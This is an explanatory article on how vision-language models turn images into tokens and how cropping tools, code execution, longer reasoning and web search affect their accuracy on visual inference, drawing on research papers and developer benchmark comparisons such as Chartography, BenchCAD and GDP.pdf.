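# How tools and longer reasoning change what AI models can infer from images

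## How a model reads an image, and what tools and reasoning add

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to transcribe handwriting, read charts, check building plans and guess where a photograph was taken. Transcription only requires reading the words in the image. The other tasks mostly require visual inference, which means working out something the image does not state directly, such as the value of an unlabelled point on a curve. Until 2025, models usually processed the image once and then answered. Many can now write pages of reasoning, crop and measure the image with code, and search the web before answering. How much each of these contributes is still disputed.

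### From pixels to tokens

Language models work on tokens, chunks of text about the size of a short word. An image has to be converted into a sequence of similar chunks before such a model can use it. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) showed a simple way to do this in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. They cut the image into small squares, called patches, and passed the sequence of patches to a transformer, the type of neural network that language models already used.

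The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes three parts of Alibaba's open Qwen3-VL models: a vision encoder that processes the patches, a small network called a merger, and the language model itself. *ResVision* (2026) traces an image through Qwen3.8, a later open model in the same family. The encoder cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Transformer layers then update each patch's list with information from the other patches. Finally, the merger joins each block of two by two patches into one visual token, which covers 32 by 32 pixels. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels therefore becomes 4,096 patches and then 1,024 visual tokens, and the language model receives those tokens but not the pixels.

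Some designs first divide a large image into tiles. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) describes a typical version, in which a tile might measure 448 by 448 pixels and become 256 tokens. The encoder processes each tile separately, so it cannot combine information from neighbouring patches on opposite sides of a tile border, and the language model has to connect the information across tiles.

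OpenAI's and Anthropic's explanations of how they count image tokens for billing indicate the grid their models use. Recent OpenAI models work with 32-pixel patches, according to OpenAI's developer guide to images. *Vision*, Anthropic's equivalent guide for its Claude models, defines a visual token as a 28-by-28-pixel square, so a 1,000-by-1,000-pixel image uses 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens.

### Why large images often shrink first

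The number of tokens grows with the area of the image, and every token adds expense and computing time. Developers therefore set a limit, and software shrinks images that exceed it before they reach the encoder. The original Qwen-VL resized every image to 448 by 448 pixels, according to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), and the token count varied with image size only from Qwen2-VL onwards.

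Ceilings have risen a good deal since then. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules give these results for the same 4K image, 3,840 by 2,160 pixels:

| Model | Size after shrinking | Share of the original pixels |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 (2025) | 1,365 × 768 | 13% |
| Claude, standard resolution | 1,456 × 819 | 14% |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,576 × 1,449 | 45% |
| GPT-6 Astra, default setting | 3,840 × 2,160 | 100% |

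Shrinking an image to an eighth of its pixels does little harm to a portrait, but it can erase the small print on a scanned contract. Anthropic warns developers that resizing may make text less legible. A model cannot recover the lost print by reasoning longer over the image tokens, but a crop from the original file can restore it.

Shrinking explains only part of why models misread images. GPT-6 Astra keeps an image at its original size by default, up to 65,535 pixels on a side, and OpenAI's servers reject any image that needs more than 30,000 patches. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6,000 by 6,000 image on GPT-5.6, which needs 35,344 patches at full size and fits only if the developer accepts a reduction to 2,500. Even with these limits, OpenAI's guide lists small text, rotated text, counting, and graphs that depend on solid or dashed lines among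 the things its models may get wrong.

### One look, with or without reasoning

The simplest way to use such a model is to ask for a single-pass answer, which the model gives after encoding the image once, without written reasoning or tools. With extended reasoning, the model writes text to itself before answering but receives no new input. The reasoning budget limits how much it may write, and developers often expose this limit as an "effort" setting.

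*Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (Su, Xia and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, calls this kind of reasoning "thinking about images" and expresses it as a formula. An encoder Φ turns the image *I* into features *v* = Φ(*I*) once, and *v* stays fixed while the model writes. The model draws each word from P(next word | words so far, *v*, *Q*), where *Q* is the question.

In current models, *v* is a grid of hundreds or thousands of tokens, so the survey understates it by describing it as a single static vector. The formula lets the model use all of these tokens for every word it writes. Reasoning can therefore help the model compare two bars, redo a sum, or detect that its first reading makes no sense, but it cannot supply a detail that *v* lacks.

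"Thinking with images" changes the formula to P(next step | steps so far, *I*, *Q*), where a step may be text or a new image. Su and colleagues allow the new image to come from an outside tool, from code, or from the model itself. Most researchers who test the idea use the term more narrowly, for extended reasoning in which tools produce new views of the image.

### Tools, observations and the loop

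An image tool is an operation that the model can call on an image, such as cropping, zooming, rotating, or running a Python program the model has written for the task. The tool runs outside the model, on the stored image file, and returns an observation, such as a picture or a distance in pixels. A returned picture goes through the encoder, as the original did, and adds new visual tokens.

Web search also returns observations. Unlike a crop, which gives a better view of something already in the file, a web page can supply facts that were never in it, such as which town has a church with that particular spire.

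An agentic loop is a series of rounds in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (Doshi, 2026), Google's announcement of the feature, names the steps Think, Act and Observe. The model first studies the question and the image and makes a plan (Think). It then writes and runs Python code that alters the image or calculates something from it (Act). The result enters the context window, the text and images that the model can draw on, and the model inspects it before answering or starting another round (Observe).

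In an OpenAI demonstration from April 2025, a user uploads a photograph of a notebook and asks what the writing on it says. OpenAI's *Tänka med bilder* (2025), the Swedish edition of the launch post for the models o3 and o4-mini, includes o3's working. The model loads the file, finds that the text is upside down and rotates the picture. It then crops the lower part, where the writing is, and turns the crop the right way up. After 20 seconds it answers: "4th February – finish roadmap."

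A single-pass answer would have had to read the upside-down handwriting from the first encoding. In the loop, each step depended on the previous observation, since the model had no reason to rotate anything until it had seen the page. The process was also a bit clumsy, as the model loaded the photograph, found the text upside down and decided to rotate it, then repeated these steps before considering cropping.

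In a second demonstration in the same post, the user asks o3 to solve a maze and draw the path in red. The model's code at first reads every pixel as black, because the maze consists of black lines on a transparent background. After printing some pixel values, the model identifies the problem and uses the transparency data to tell walls from corridors. It then finds the two openings and runs a breadth-first search (a standard algorithm that explores outward from the start one step at a time), which gives a path 1,144 pixels long. The whole process takes 1 minute 44 seconds. An ordinary program did most of the solving, and a closer view of the image contributed little. "Image tools" therefore covers both seeing an image better and running calculations on it, and a gain from one may not carry over to the other. OpenAI picked both examples, so they illustrate how the loop runs but don't show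 how often it succeeds.

### Where the loop came from

Earlier systems spread the work over several programs. Su and colleagues start their history with Socratic Models (2022), in which a vision-language model described the picture to a text-only language model in a written dialogue. In MM-REACT (2023), a text-only model sent subtasks to specialised vision programs. In both systems, the model that did the reasoning received only text about the image. LLaVA-Plus (2023) came closer to the current arrangement by training a vision-language model on 158,000 examples to pick the right tool from a repository of skills. V* (2023) trained a model to search images for visual details, and its test questions became a standard benchmark.

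OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025. Both models crop, zoom and rotate images as part of their own reasoning, without a separate specialised model. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) reported 95.7% accuracy on the V* benchmark and called it largely solved. It also reported that the models made redundant tool calls, could misread a crop even when they had cropped the right place, and might try different approaches on repeated attempts at the same problem, some of which led to wrong answers.

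Google followed on 27 January 2026 with Agentic Vision, for which it reported a quality gain of 5 to 10% on most vision benchmarks. The Decoder, in *Google Deepmind gives Gemini 3 Flash the ability to actively explore images*, pointed out that o3 already had similar abilities. Gemini 3 Flash was less independent than o3 at launch in that, according to Doshi, it needed an explicit instruction to rotate an image, the step that the notebook required. It did zoom in on small details unprompted. Google planned to add web search and reverse image search later. Among research models, DeepEyes-v2 and R1V4 had already added web search to their image tools, according to *Beyond the Eye* (2026).

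OpenAI's 2025 models, o3 and o4-mini, are no longer in ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove o4-mini on 13 February 2026, and a note on the launch post now confirms that it has removed o3 too. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists the shutdown dates for developers using its programming interface as 23 October 2026 for o4-mini and 11 December 2026 for o3.

### The conditions that studies compare

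Experiments on this subject set some of the following conditions against each other:

| Condition | Written reasoning before the answer | New observations |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | None | None |
| Reasoning only | Yes | None |
| Reasoning with image tools | Yes | Crops, rotated views, measurements, output of code |
| Reasoning with image tools and search | Yes | All of these, plus web pages |

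The tool gain is a model's accuracy with tools minus the same model's accuracy without them, in percentage points. A no-tools test is any evaluation that withholds tools. "Without tools" is ambiguous here because it fits both of the top two rows. In September 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a long report on a new model's abilities and risks, for Claude Fable 5.1. For its chart-reading test, the company set reasoning effort to the maximum in every run, with and without tools. The runs with tools added a cropping tool and a container, which is a closed-off computing environment, with the image file and standard software libraries inside. The difference between the two scores therefore measures what tools add to a model that already reasons at length, and it doesn't show how well the model would do in a single pass.

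At the launch of o3, by contrast, OpenAI compared its new models with their predecessors. The training, the reasoning and the tools had all changed together, so the improvement is not a tool gain in the sense above. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, ran a tighter comparison. They kept the model, its weights and the method of generating text the same, and changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's question, so that one version offered tools and the other did not. They call the version without tools "direct inference". Their definition rules out only the tools, so direct inference need not be a single pass.

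The toolkits also vary. *VisualNeedle* (2026), a benchmark of search in crowded scenes, has one setting with only cropping and another that adds image enhancement and annotation. Wang and colleagues tested some models that can only request a crop through a fixed command and one that writes its own code.

Part of the gain from tools can come from longer reasoning, even when the model and the effort setting stay the same. Wang and colleagues found that their models used far more tokens with tools than without. Some of those tokens encode the cropped images, and others are text from further reasoning about the question.

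## Why extra steps could help: the theory

Tools and longer reasoning could help a model answer questions about an image in five ways. Cropping can recover detail that was lost when software shrank the image. Written reasoning can make better use of the detail the model already has. Code can replace an estimate with an exact calculation. A draft answer gives the model something to check. A web search can add facts that the image doesn't contain. Each should help with a different kind of question, so researchers can test them separately.

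### Detail lost when the image shrinks

Suppose a 4,000 by 3,000 pixel photo includes a sign with letters 20 pixels high, and a service shrinks images wider than 1,600 pixels to that width. All lengths fall to 1,600/4,000 = 0.4 of the original, so the model receives letters 8 pixels high. If the model instead crops an 800 by 600 pixel area around the sign from the stored file, the crop is within the limit and the letters stay 20 pixels high. Enlarging that crop to 1,600 by 1,200 makes them 40 pixels high. The software creates the extra pixels by interpolating between the existing ones, so enlarging the crop adds no detail, but each letter now covers more patches.

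Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, express this as S = ms/t, where S is the number of visual tokens the target spans on each side, m is the target's size in original pixels, s is the scale at which the model receives the image, and t is the width of one token in pixels. With 32-pixel tokens, the letters on the sign span 0.25 of a token in the shrunken photo, 0.63 in the crop and 1.25 in the enlarged crop.

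Reaching the same S for the whole photo would require the full photo at the enlarged crop's scale, which would take about 47,000 tokens. The enlarged crop and the shrunken photo take about 1,900 each.

Whether 8-pixel letters are too small to read depends on the model. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) tested how well seven recent models could read random five-character codes on a plain background. On the smallest canvas, where shrinking mattered least, every model could read half the codes at a letter height of 6 pixels or less. Current models could therefore probably read the sign even after shrinking, but letters shrunk from 10 pixels to 4 would usually be illegible. Under the limits described earlier, recent Claude models receive the same photo at 2,212 pixels wide, with the sign's letters 11 pixels high. Under OpenAI's default setting, the letters are 20 pixels high.

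### What new information each step can add

Let Y be the correct answer, X the full image and Z the shrunken view that the model received. Conditional mutual information, written I(Y; C | Z), is how much learning C reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already has Z. For example, if a house number in Z is equally likely to end in 3 or 8, there is one bit of uncertainty about the answer. If C is a sharp crop that settles the matter, it supplies the whole bit, while a blurry crop that only shifts the odds to 90 to 10 supplies about half a bit.

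If the model writes text T from Z alone, then I(Y; T | Z) = 0, because no computation on data can increase the information the data carry about something else (the data processing inequality). A crop C from the original file X can have I(Y; C | Z) > 0, because Z lacks part of X, but I(Y; C | X) = 0, because everything in the crop is already in X. A search result R can add information to both Z and X, since a web page may contain facts that nobody could work out from the picture.

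The argument needs some assumptions:

- The question and the model's stored knowledge, meaning whatever training left in its weights, stay fixed and count as known from the start. Suppose the model has learned that houses on that side of the street have odd numbers. Its reasoning can then rule out the 8, but an ideal reader of Z with the same knowledge would have done so already, so the text has added no information. A comparison between two differently trained models breaks this assumption.
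- Any randomness in how the model writes its text has no connection with the answer except through Z.
- The reader of Z has unlimited computing power.

The last of these is plainly false for a real model. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with the example of intercepted, encrypted messages. These contain as much information, in the ordinary sense, about the enemy's plans as the decrypted messages, but a reader who can't break the code can use only the decrypted ones.

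They therefore define information relative to a family 𝒱 of predictors the reader can use. H_𝒱(Y | Z) is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in 𝒱 can achieve when predicting Y from Z, where surprise is the negative log of the probability assigned to the right answer. Usable information is how much Z lowers this surprise, H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y | Z). If 𝒱 contains every possible predictor, this equals ordinary mutual information. For a more limited reader, computation can increase usable information, as decrypting a message does. Extended reasoning can therefore raise accuracy a great deal without adding any information about Y in the ordinary sense.

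### What a crop contributes

The best-known experiment on small targets predates most tool-using models. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, took questions about text in photos and sorted them by how much of the photo the answer occupied. "Small" meant less than 0.5% of the area and "large" meant 5% or more. They then added a crop around the correct spot, using boxes that came with the data. Accuracy, in percent, changed as follows:

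| Model | Small: no crop → crop | Large: no crop → crop |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.1 → 55.8 | 36.3 → 45.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4 → 70.0 | 50.7 → 57.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 56.4 → 70.4 | 68.6 → 71.1 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 → 75.6 | 69.2 → 71.7 |

Crops helped far more with small targets than with large ones, which is consistent with the resolution argument. In the open models, Zhang and colleagues also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input. The models gave extra weight to the correct region whether their answers were right or wrong, so they had more trouble making out the text than finding it.

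A crop removes the background, spreads the target over more tokens and sometimes supplies pixels that the model never received. In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these effects. They collected 2,753 cases in which one of three open models failed on the first view and succeeded after a zoom into the original image. They then replaced that zoom with simpler substitutes, such as the region's existing tokens or an enlargement of the already shrunken pixels. As a control, they did the same to a random region of equal size.

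Even when the first view had 17 times fewer pixels than the original, enlarging the shrunken pixels fixed 47% to 73% of the failures. Using the random regions instead fixed 1% to 3%. Only 23% to 50% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, needed new pixels, and this fell to 12% to 23% when the first view had 4 times fewer pixels than the original. When Ge and colleagues allowed any degree of enlargement, 68% to 94% of the failures at the coarsest setting needed no new pixels. Failures involving text needed new pixels more often than those involving objects.

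So most of these crops helped the model use information it already had, and a gain from cropping is weak evidence that the model lacked the pixels. In principle, the service could get much of the same gain without a tool by enlarging the image before the model first processes it.

*ResVision* offers an explanation for this. The vision encoder of Qwen3.8 blurs fine patterns, so a simple decoder could recover stripes from its tokens only if the stripes repeated at intervals of about 42 pixels or more. This complicates the information argument slightly, because the tokens contain less information than Z. An enlarged copy of Z adds no information to Z, but it can restore some that the first set of tokens lost.

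In another test, the encoder's tokens contained the information, but the language model failed to use it. The experimenters placed between 6 and 20 shapes in a strip covered by ten tokens. A simple classifier could read the correct count from the tokens every time. The language model was right in at least 93% of cases when there were fewer shapes than tokens, and never right when there were more.

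Commercial models also benefit from seeing crops of a photo, whether or not the whole photo has to be shrunk. Vohra and Xu asked 601 questions about small details in large photos, sending each photo once whole and once as an overview plus up to nine tiles cut from the original. When Claude had to shrink the whole photo, the tiles raised the accuracy of both Claude models tested by about 17 points. On photos that Claude received at full size, the tiles raised accuracy by 12.2 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 5.3 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

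### Reasoning one step after another

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence before it produces its next word. If it writes that word down and reads it back, it gets another pass through all the layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what this buys for an input of length n:

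| Reasoning steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most what shallow circuits working in parallel can compute (the class TC⁰) |
| About log n | At most what a computer with logarithmic memory can compute |
| About n | Among other things, anything a finite-state machine can do |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time (the class P) |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed set. Such a machine can track a ball under shuffled cups.

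Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a related result in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*: with T reasoning steps, a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can. They also trained small transformers on several tasks. One was composing permutations, the mathematical version of the shuffled cups. When the models had to answer at once, they either needed many layers or failed, but a few layers were enough when they could write out steps. Even shallow models could solve modular addition, which splits easily into parallel parts, without writing out steps.

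For images, this suggests that reasoning should help with tracing a wire through a circuit diagram or following a path through a maze. There is less reason to expect it to help with reading a single sign.

These theorems concern what a model could do with some setting of its weights, but training may never produce those weights. The claims that extra steps add power also rest on widely believed but unproved conjectures in complexity theory, and Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions use an idealised form of attention. Both papers take the input tokens as given, so their results don't show that extra steps help when the tokens lack the necessary image detail.

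Writing can help a model even when a question requires no long computation. In *VLMs Read Aloud*, Shi (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on images of text with characters 15 pixels high. The model could transcribe the relevant evidence for 84% of the questions. Of those questions, it answered 66.4% correctly from its own transcript and 55.7% from the image. Replacing the transcript with 200 dots worked less well, so the benefit came from the words and not just the extra tokens. In two models trained to reason before answering, the transcript's advantage over the image was smaller, at −1.5 and 6.0 points. It grew to 11.2 and 13.1 points when they had to skip their reasoning, which normally quotes the text they need. But transcribing purely pictorial evidence lowered accuracy by 8.3 points.

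Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Once Is Enough*, improved a model's use of its tokens without adding any text. Their method picks out the relevant visual tokens partway through the model's layers and condenses the rest. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on the V* benchmark by 9.9 points. Reusing tokens helped much less in Ge and colleagues' experiment, where it fixed just 4% to 19% of failures at the coarsest setting. The two results are compatible, because token reuse worked better in Ge and colleagues' experiment as the first view approached full resolution, and Mao and colleagues say their method can't recover what the encoder has removed.

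### Exact calculation and checked drafts

Suppose the gridlines for 40 and 60 on a chart are 80 pixels apart, and the top of a bar is 48 pixels above the lower line. The bar's value is 40 + 20 × 48/80 = 52. An image token 32 pixels tall covers 8 units on this scale, so a model that answers from tokens has to place the top of the bar within a small fraction of a token. A program can find the edge to the nearest pixel, or 0.25 units. The model still has to choose the right bar and gridlines and notice if the axis is logarithmic, because a mistake in any of these will make the result wrong even if the program measures the edge precisely.

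Code that opens the stored file has access to X, so it can add information just as a crop can. Code that only sums figures the model has already copied out adds no information, but it prevents arithmetic errors. Sometimes a program can do nearly the whole task. Template matching, for example, searches an architectural drawing for every copy of a symbol by sliding an example across the page and scoring the fit at each position. Shi, Gan and Jiang describe it as a strong method when a clean example is available.

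Drafting an answer first can help if checking an answer is easier than producing one. In one of the reading-aloud experiments, Shi inserted an answer into the reasoning of two models before they replied. When the inserted answer was correct, the models adopted it 90% and 94% of the time, often on questions they had got wrong unaided. When it was a wrong name from the same text, they adopted it 23% and 37% of the time. The models could evidently recognise many correct answers that they had failed to produce.

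### Facts from outside the image

A photo of a bridge may show its name on a plate but not the year it opened. Examining the photo more closely can't supply the year, and longer reasoning can do so only if the model has already learned it. The model probably has for a famous bridge, so a search adds little. Searching is more useful for a village footbridge, whose opening year the model is less likely to have learned. Search also depends on the earlier steps, because a misread name will bring up a page about another bridge.

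### Predictions

If this account is right, each kind of step should help with some questions and do little for others:

| Extra step | Should help most with | Evidence against the account |
|---|---|---|
| Crop from the original | Small targets in large images | Equal gains on large targets |
| Reasoning alone | Several dependent steps about legible content | Gains on detail that the first view lacks |
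| Code | Measuring, counting, finding paths | Equal gains on naming objects |
| Web search | Obscure facts about something the model can identify | Equal gains when the image contains the answer |

Good evidence already supports the prediction about crops. Shi and colleagues sent 12 models about 187,000 requests, most of them to locate every copy of some small object. When objects spanned less than 1.5 tokens, splitting the image without shrinking any part raised the share of objects found by 10 to 46 percentage points on average. Some common methods rescale the image before splitting it, which can leave objects smaller than they were in the whole image. This lowered the share found in 19 of 21 combinations of model and data.

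If a model relies on what it sees in a crop, replacing it with a wrong crop should lower accuracy. If accuracy stays the same, the gain from cropping probably didn't come from the pixels in the crop. *When Should a VLM Look?* (2026) includes a case in which random patches raised the score of the right answer more than the real crop did.

### Why extra steps can lower accuracy

Conditional mutual information is never negative, so extra input can't make an ideal reader's predictions worse on average. Xu and colleagues keep this property for limited readers by requiring "optional ignorance", which means the reader can always disregard the extra input. Real models aren't guaranteed to be able to do this, since everything in the context can affect the next word.

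Longer procedures also have more places to go wrong. If an answer needs five steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five succeed only 77% of the time. Choosing the crop is a particularly weak step. At the coarsest setting in Ge and colleagues' experiment, the boxes the models chose covered the target for only 19% to 62% of questions. Even zooming into the correct region turned some right answers into wrong ones. More pixels can also make results worse. When Shi, Gan and Jiang sent full architectural drawings through GPT-5.6's high-resolution mode, F1, a score that penalises both missed and false detections, fell from 0.89 to 0.33.

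Crops may show too little or too much. According to *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025), the model DeepEyes often crops areas too small to be informative, while Pixel-Reasoner's crops include a lot of irrelevant material. A tight crop also removes the target's surroundings. When the model in the *ResVision* tests saw only an enlarged crop, it located the target in the full scene 40% to 48% of the time, compared with 72% when it saw the full image as well. Zhang and colleagues found that their automatic crops helped least with counting and with relations between objects, where the evidence may lie in several places. An irrelevant view can also mislead the reasoning. Su and colleagues describe a model that responds to a flawed image with a coherent but entirely irrelevant analysis of wood grain and varnish.

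An early guess can have a similar effect. Each word a model writes depends on the words before it, so once it has written "the sign says Elm Street", later sentences that agree become more likely, and the model may go on to justify a misreading. The wrong names that Shi's models adopted are consistent with this, although the experimenter supplied the guess in that experiment.

Checking can also spoil right answers, and it spoils more of them as the model's first answers improve. Suppose a check corrects 30% of a model's wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones. A model that starts at 70% accuracy gains 9 percentage points and loses 7, ending at 72%, while one that starts at 90% gains 3 and loses 9, ending at 84%.

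## Developers' tests of the same model with and without tools

Developers sometimes measure the gain from tools directly by giving one model the same questions with and without them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes three such comparisons, on charts, mechanical parts and professional documents, for Fable 5.1 and two earlier models, Fable 5 and Opus 5. All three tests used the set-up described earlier for charts, with maximum effort in every run and a cropping tool and a container in the runs with tools. Each score is the average of five runs.

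| Test | Model | Without tools | With tools | Tool gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography (% correct) | Fable 5.1 | 42.6 | 86.2 | 43.6 |
| | Fable 5 | 36.6 | 84.2 | 47.6 |
| | Opus 5 | 29.6 | 83.0 | 53.4 |
| BenchCAD (overlap, 0 to 1) | Fable 5.1 | 0.437 | 0.843 | 0.406 |
| | Fable 5 | 0.376 | 0.675 | 0.299 |
| | Opus 5 | 0.366 | 0.821 | 0.455 |
| GDP.pdf (% of conditions met) | Fable 5.1 | 85.4 | 85.1 | −0.3 |
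| | Fable 5 | 82.7 | 87.1 | 4.4 |
| | Opus 5 | 83.4 | 85.5 | 2.1 |

On charts and mechanical parts, models scored 1.8 to 2.8 times as high with tools as without them. On documents, tools improved scores only a little, and they didn't improve Fable 5.1's results at all.

Even without tools, the models reasoned before answering, using adaptive thinking, a mode in which the model decides how long to reason. It can be hard to make such a model answer without reasoning first. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide to a later model, telling that model to answer directly didn't stop it from thinking at medium effort or above.

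### Specialised charts

Surge AI, which makes data and tests for AI developers, created Chartography, a benchmark of 100 tasks on chart types that older benchmarks rarely include, such as Kaplan–Meier curves (which show the share of patients still alive over time), Sankey diagrams (which show flows as bands of different widths), wind roses and 3D surface plots. People can read some of these charts more precisely than others, so experts set a separate range of acceptable answers for each chart.

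Such charts combine two of the difficulties described earlier. A step in a survival curve may cover only a fraction of a visual token, which cropping should help with, and the answer often depends on an exact position, which code can measure. The theory therefore predicts a gain on this test, though the test doesn't separate the effect of cropping from that of measuring with code.

A hundred charts is a small sample, even with repeated runs. When a score on 100 tasks is used to estimate performance on similar charts in general, its standard error can be as high as √(0.25/100), or 5 percentage points. Gains of 44 to 53 points are far too large to be explained by Surge AI's choice of charts. But the three models' scores with tools span only 3.2 points, compared with 13 points without tools, so they are weak evidence of which model reads charts best once it has tools.

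Anthropic's graph of the results also includes scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Surge AI tested both models without tools, and Gemini at medium effort, so their scores aren't comparable with Claude's 86.2%.

### Rebuilding parts from pictures

BenchCAD tests whether a model can turn pictures of a mechanical part into a program that builds it. It contains 17,900 programs in CadQuery, a Python library for describing solid objects, and covers 106 families of industrial parts. About half the families follow published engineering standards. In the task Anthropic used, the model sees a part from several angles and writes CadQuery code to reproduce it.

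The score measures how much the two solids overlap. The grader divides space into small cubes, called voxels, and finds which ones each solid fills. If *A* is the set of voxels in the correct part and *B* the set in the model's part, the score is

IoU = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

or the number of voxels that both solids fill, divided by the number that at least one of them fills. "IoU" stands for intersection over union.

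The score depends mostly on overall shape and proportions. Suppose the correct part is a solid block measuring 10 by 10 by 10 voxels. A model that makes it 10 by 10 by 8 fills 800 of the 1,000 voxels and scores 0.8. If the model makes a block of the right size but places it 2 voxels to one side, the two blocks share 800 voxels and together cover 1,200, so the score is 0.67 unless the grader aligns them first. If the correct part had a hole 2 by 2 voxels wide running through it, a model that left the hole out would still score 960/1,000 = 0.96, even though a bolt would no longer fit.

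An average also doesn't show how the scores are spread. Fable 5.1's average of 0.437 without tools could come from parts that all overlap by a bit less than half or, if failures count as zero, from a mix of near-perfect parts and programs that failed to run.

Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to the model checking its work. With tools, the model can look at an intermediate result, compare it with the pictures and correct the program. A model that can run its code will also catch errors unrelated to vision, such as a misspelled command, so part of the BenchCAD gain probably comes from better programming rather than better visual inference.

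Models' skill at using tools seems to vary separately from their skill at reading images. Fable 5 and Opus 5 scored almost the same without tools, but Opus 5 scored 0.146 higher with them.

Anthropic made two changes to the test that could affect scores. It corrected a typo in the original instructions that swapped all four camera positions, which would have led a model that followed them carefully to misidentify the side of the part it was viewing. It also changed the grader to accept a kind of CadQuery output that had previously caused an error even when the geometry was right, a problem Anthropic had noticed with models such as GPT-5.5. The Claude scores come from a random 1,000 of the 17,900 parts, which in Anthropic's experience gives results within 0.01 of the full set.

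Scores from different dates may not be comparable. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic corrected its earlier system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, saying it had described a change to BenchCAD's grading that the published runs did not yet include.

### Why documents gained so little

GDP.pdf, also from Surge AI, consists of 100 requests from professional work, each with its PDFs. The tasks come from ten fields, including finance, healthcare and engineering. A model might have to interpret a dosage table that runs over several pages or find a clause buried in an exhibit. Each task has a rubric, a list of conditions that a good answer should meet. Claude Opus 4.7 judges the answers, and Anthropic reports the average share of conditions met.

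The most likely reason for the small gain is that these documents are mostly text. PDFs usually store text as characters, which software can pass to a model directly, whereas a wind rose has no text version. Even when the model has to read the page as an image, printed text is often large enough to stay legible after encoding.

Results from another benchmark fit this explanation. OfficeQA Pro has 133 questions about historical US Treasury bulletins. Anthropic gave its models the documents as extracted text, and Mythos 5 scored 67.1%. Databricks, which made the benchmark, gave Fable 5 the documents as images, and it scored 57.9%. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The testing software also differed, so reading from images may account for only part of the 9-point difference.

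The scoring may also understate the benefit of tools. If a crop lets the model read one blurred figure in a long document, the model might meet only one more of many scoring conditions, whereas in Chartography a single reading can decide the whole task. Many of the remaining mistakes may also be errors of interpretation. For example, a sharper view of a contract doesn't help a model that has read every word but misunderstood which clause takes priority.

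In the runs without tools, Anthropic truncated PDFs that exceeded the 32-megabyte limit on requests, whereas in the runs with tools the PDF was in the container. This difference should have favoured tools, but Fable 5.1 gained nothing from them. The missing pages could account for some of Fable 5's 4.4-point gain.

The size of Fable 5's gain is uncertain. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the model's June launch, gives its GDP.pdf scores as 72.7% in Anthropic's set-up and 87.6% with Python tools, a gain of 14.9 points. The September score with tools is almost the same, at 87.1%, but the score without tools is exactly ten points higher, at 82.7%. A misprint or a change in how Anthropic supplied the documents could explain this. Mowshowitz also gives a score of 29.8% for Fable 5 and attributes the improvement over that score to Anthropic's set-up and tools. However,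 the 29.8% counts only answers that met every condition, so much of the difference may come from Anthropic's more lenient scoring.

### Effort and cost

Wang and colleagues' models used far more tokens with tools than without, so Claude's tools may have helped only because they led the model to use more tokens.

Anthropic ran each model on Chartography and BenchCAD five times at each of several effort levels, with and without tools, and plotted the scores against cost. On Chartography with tools, Fable 5.1 scored higher than Fable 5 for the same cost across the range, and beat Opus 5 at the higher effort levels. On BenchCAD, scores rose substantially with more computation, especially when the model had tools to check its work.

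Anthropic concludes that using code to manipulate, analyse and crop images "can be significantly more cost-effective than simply enabling adaptive thinking". Spending on tool use can improve the score more than spending the same amount on reasoning over the original image, so it is hard to attribute the whole gain from tools to extra computation.

Prices may contribute to this result. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page, gives Fable 5.1's prices as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A crop enlarged to the largest 16:9 size that Claude accepts takes 92 × 52 = 4,784 tokens, which cost about 5 cents, the same as roughly 960 tokens of written reasoning. In later rounds, the model can reread the crop from a cache for a fortieth of the input price. The model also has to write the code or command for the crop, but a crop command is short. A developer with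 a different pricing scheme might find a smaller advantage.

According to Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.2, the effort setting changes how long the model reasons, how it thinks and how many tool calls it makes. If the same is true of the models in these tests, the curve without tools shows the effect of more reasoning, while the curve with tools shows the combined effect of more reasoning and more tool use. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* also warns that the same effort level can mean a different amount of thinking in Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so comparing models at equal cost is safer than comparing them at "max".

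Most users will also get lower scores than those in the system card, because the default level is "high". Anthropic describes "max" as a setting for finding the limit of a model's ability or for rare tasks where time and tokens don't matter.

### How much a crop does on its own

The system card can't separate the effect of the cropping tool from that of the container, since the models always received them together. The container alone allows a model to enlarge the image, measure distances in pixels, separate colours or run an image-processing library.

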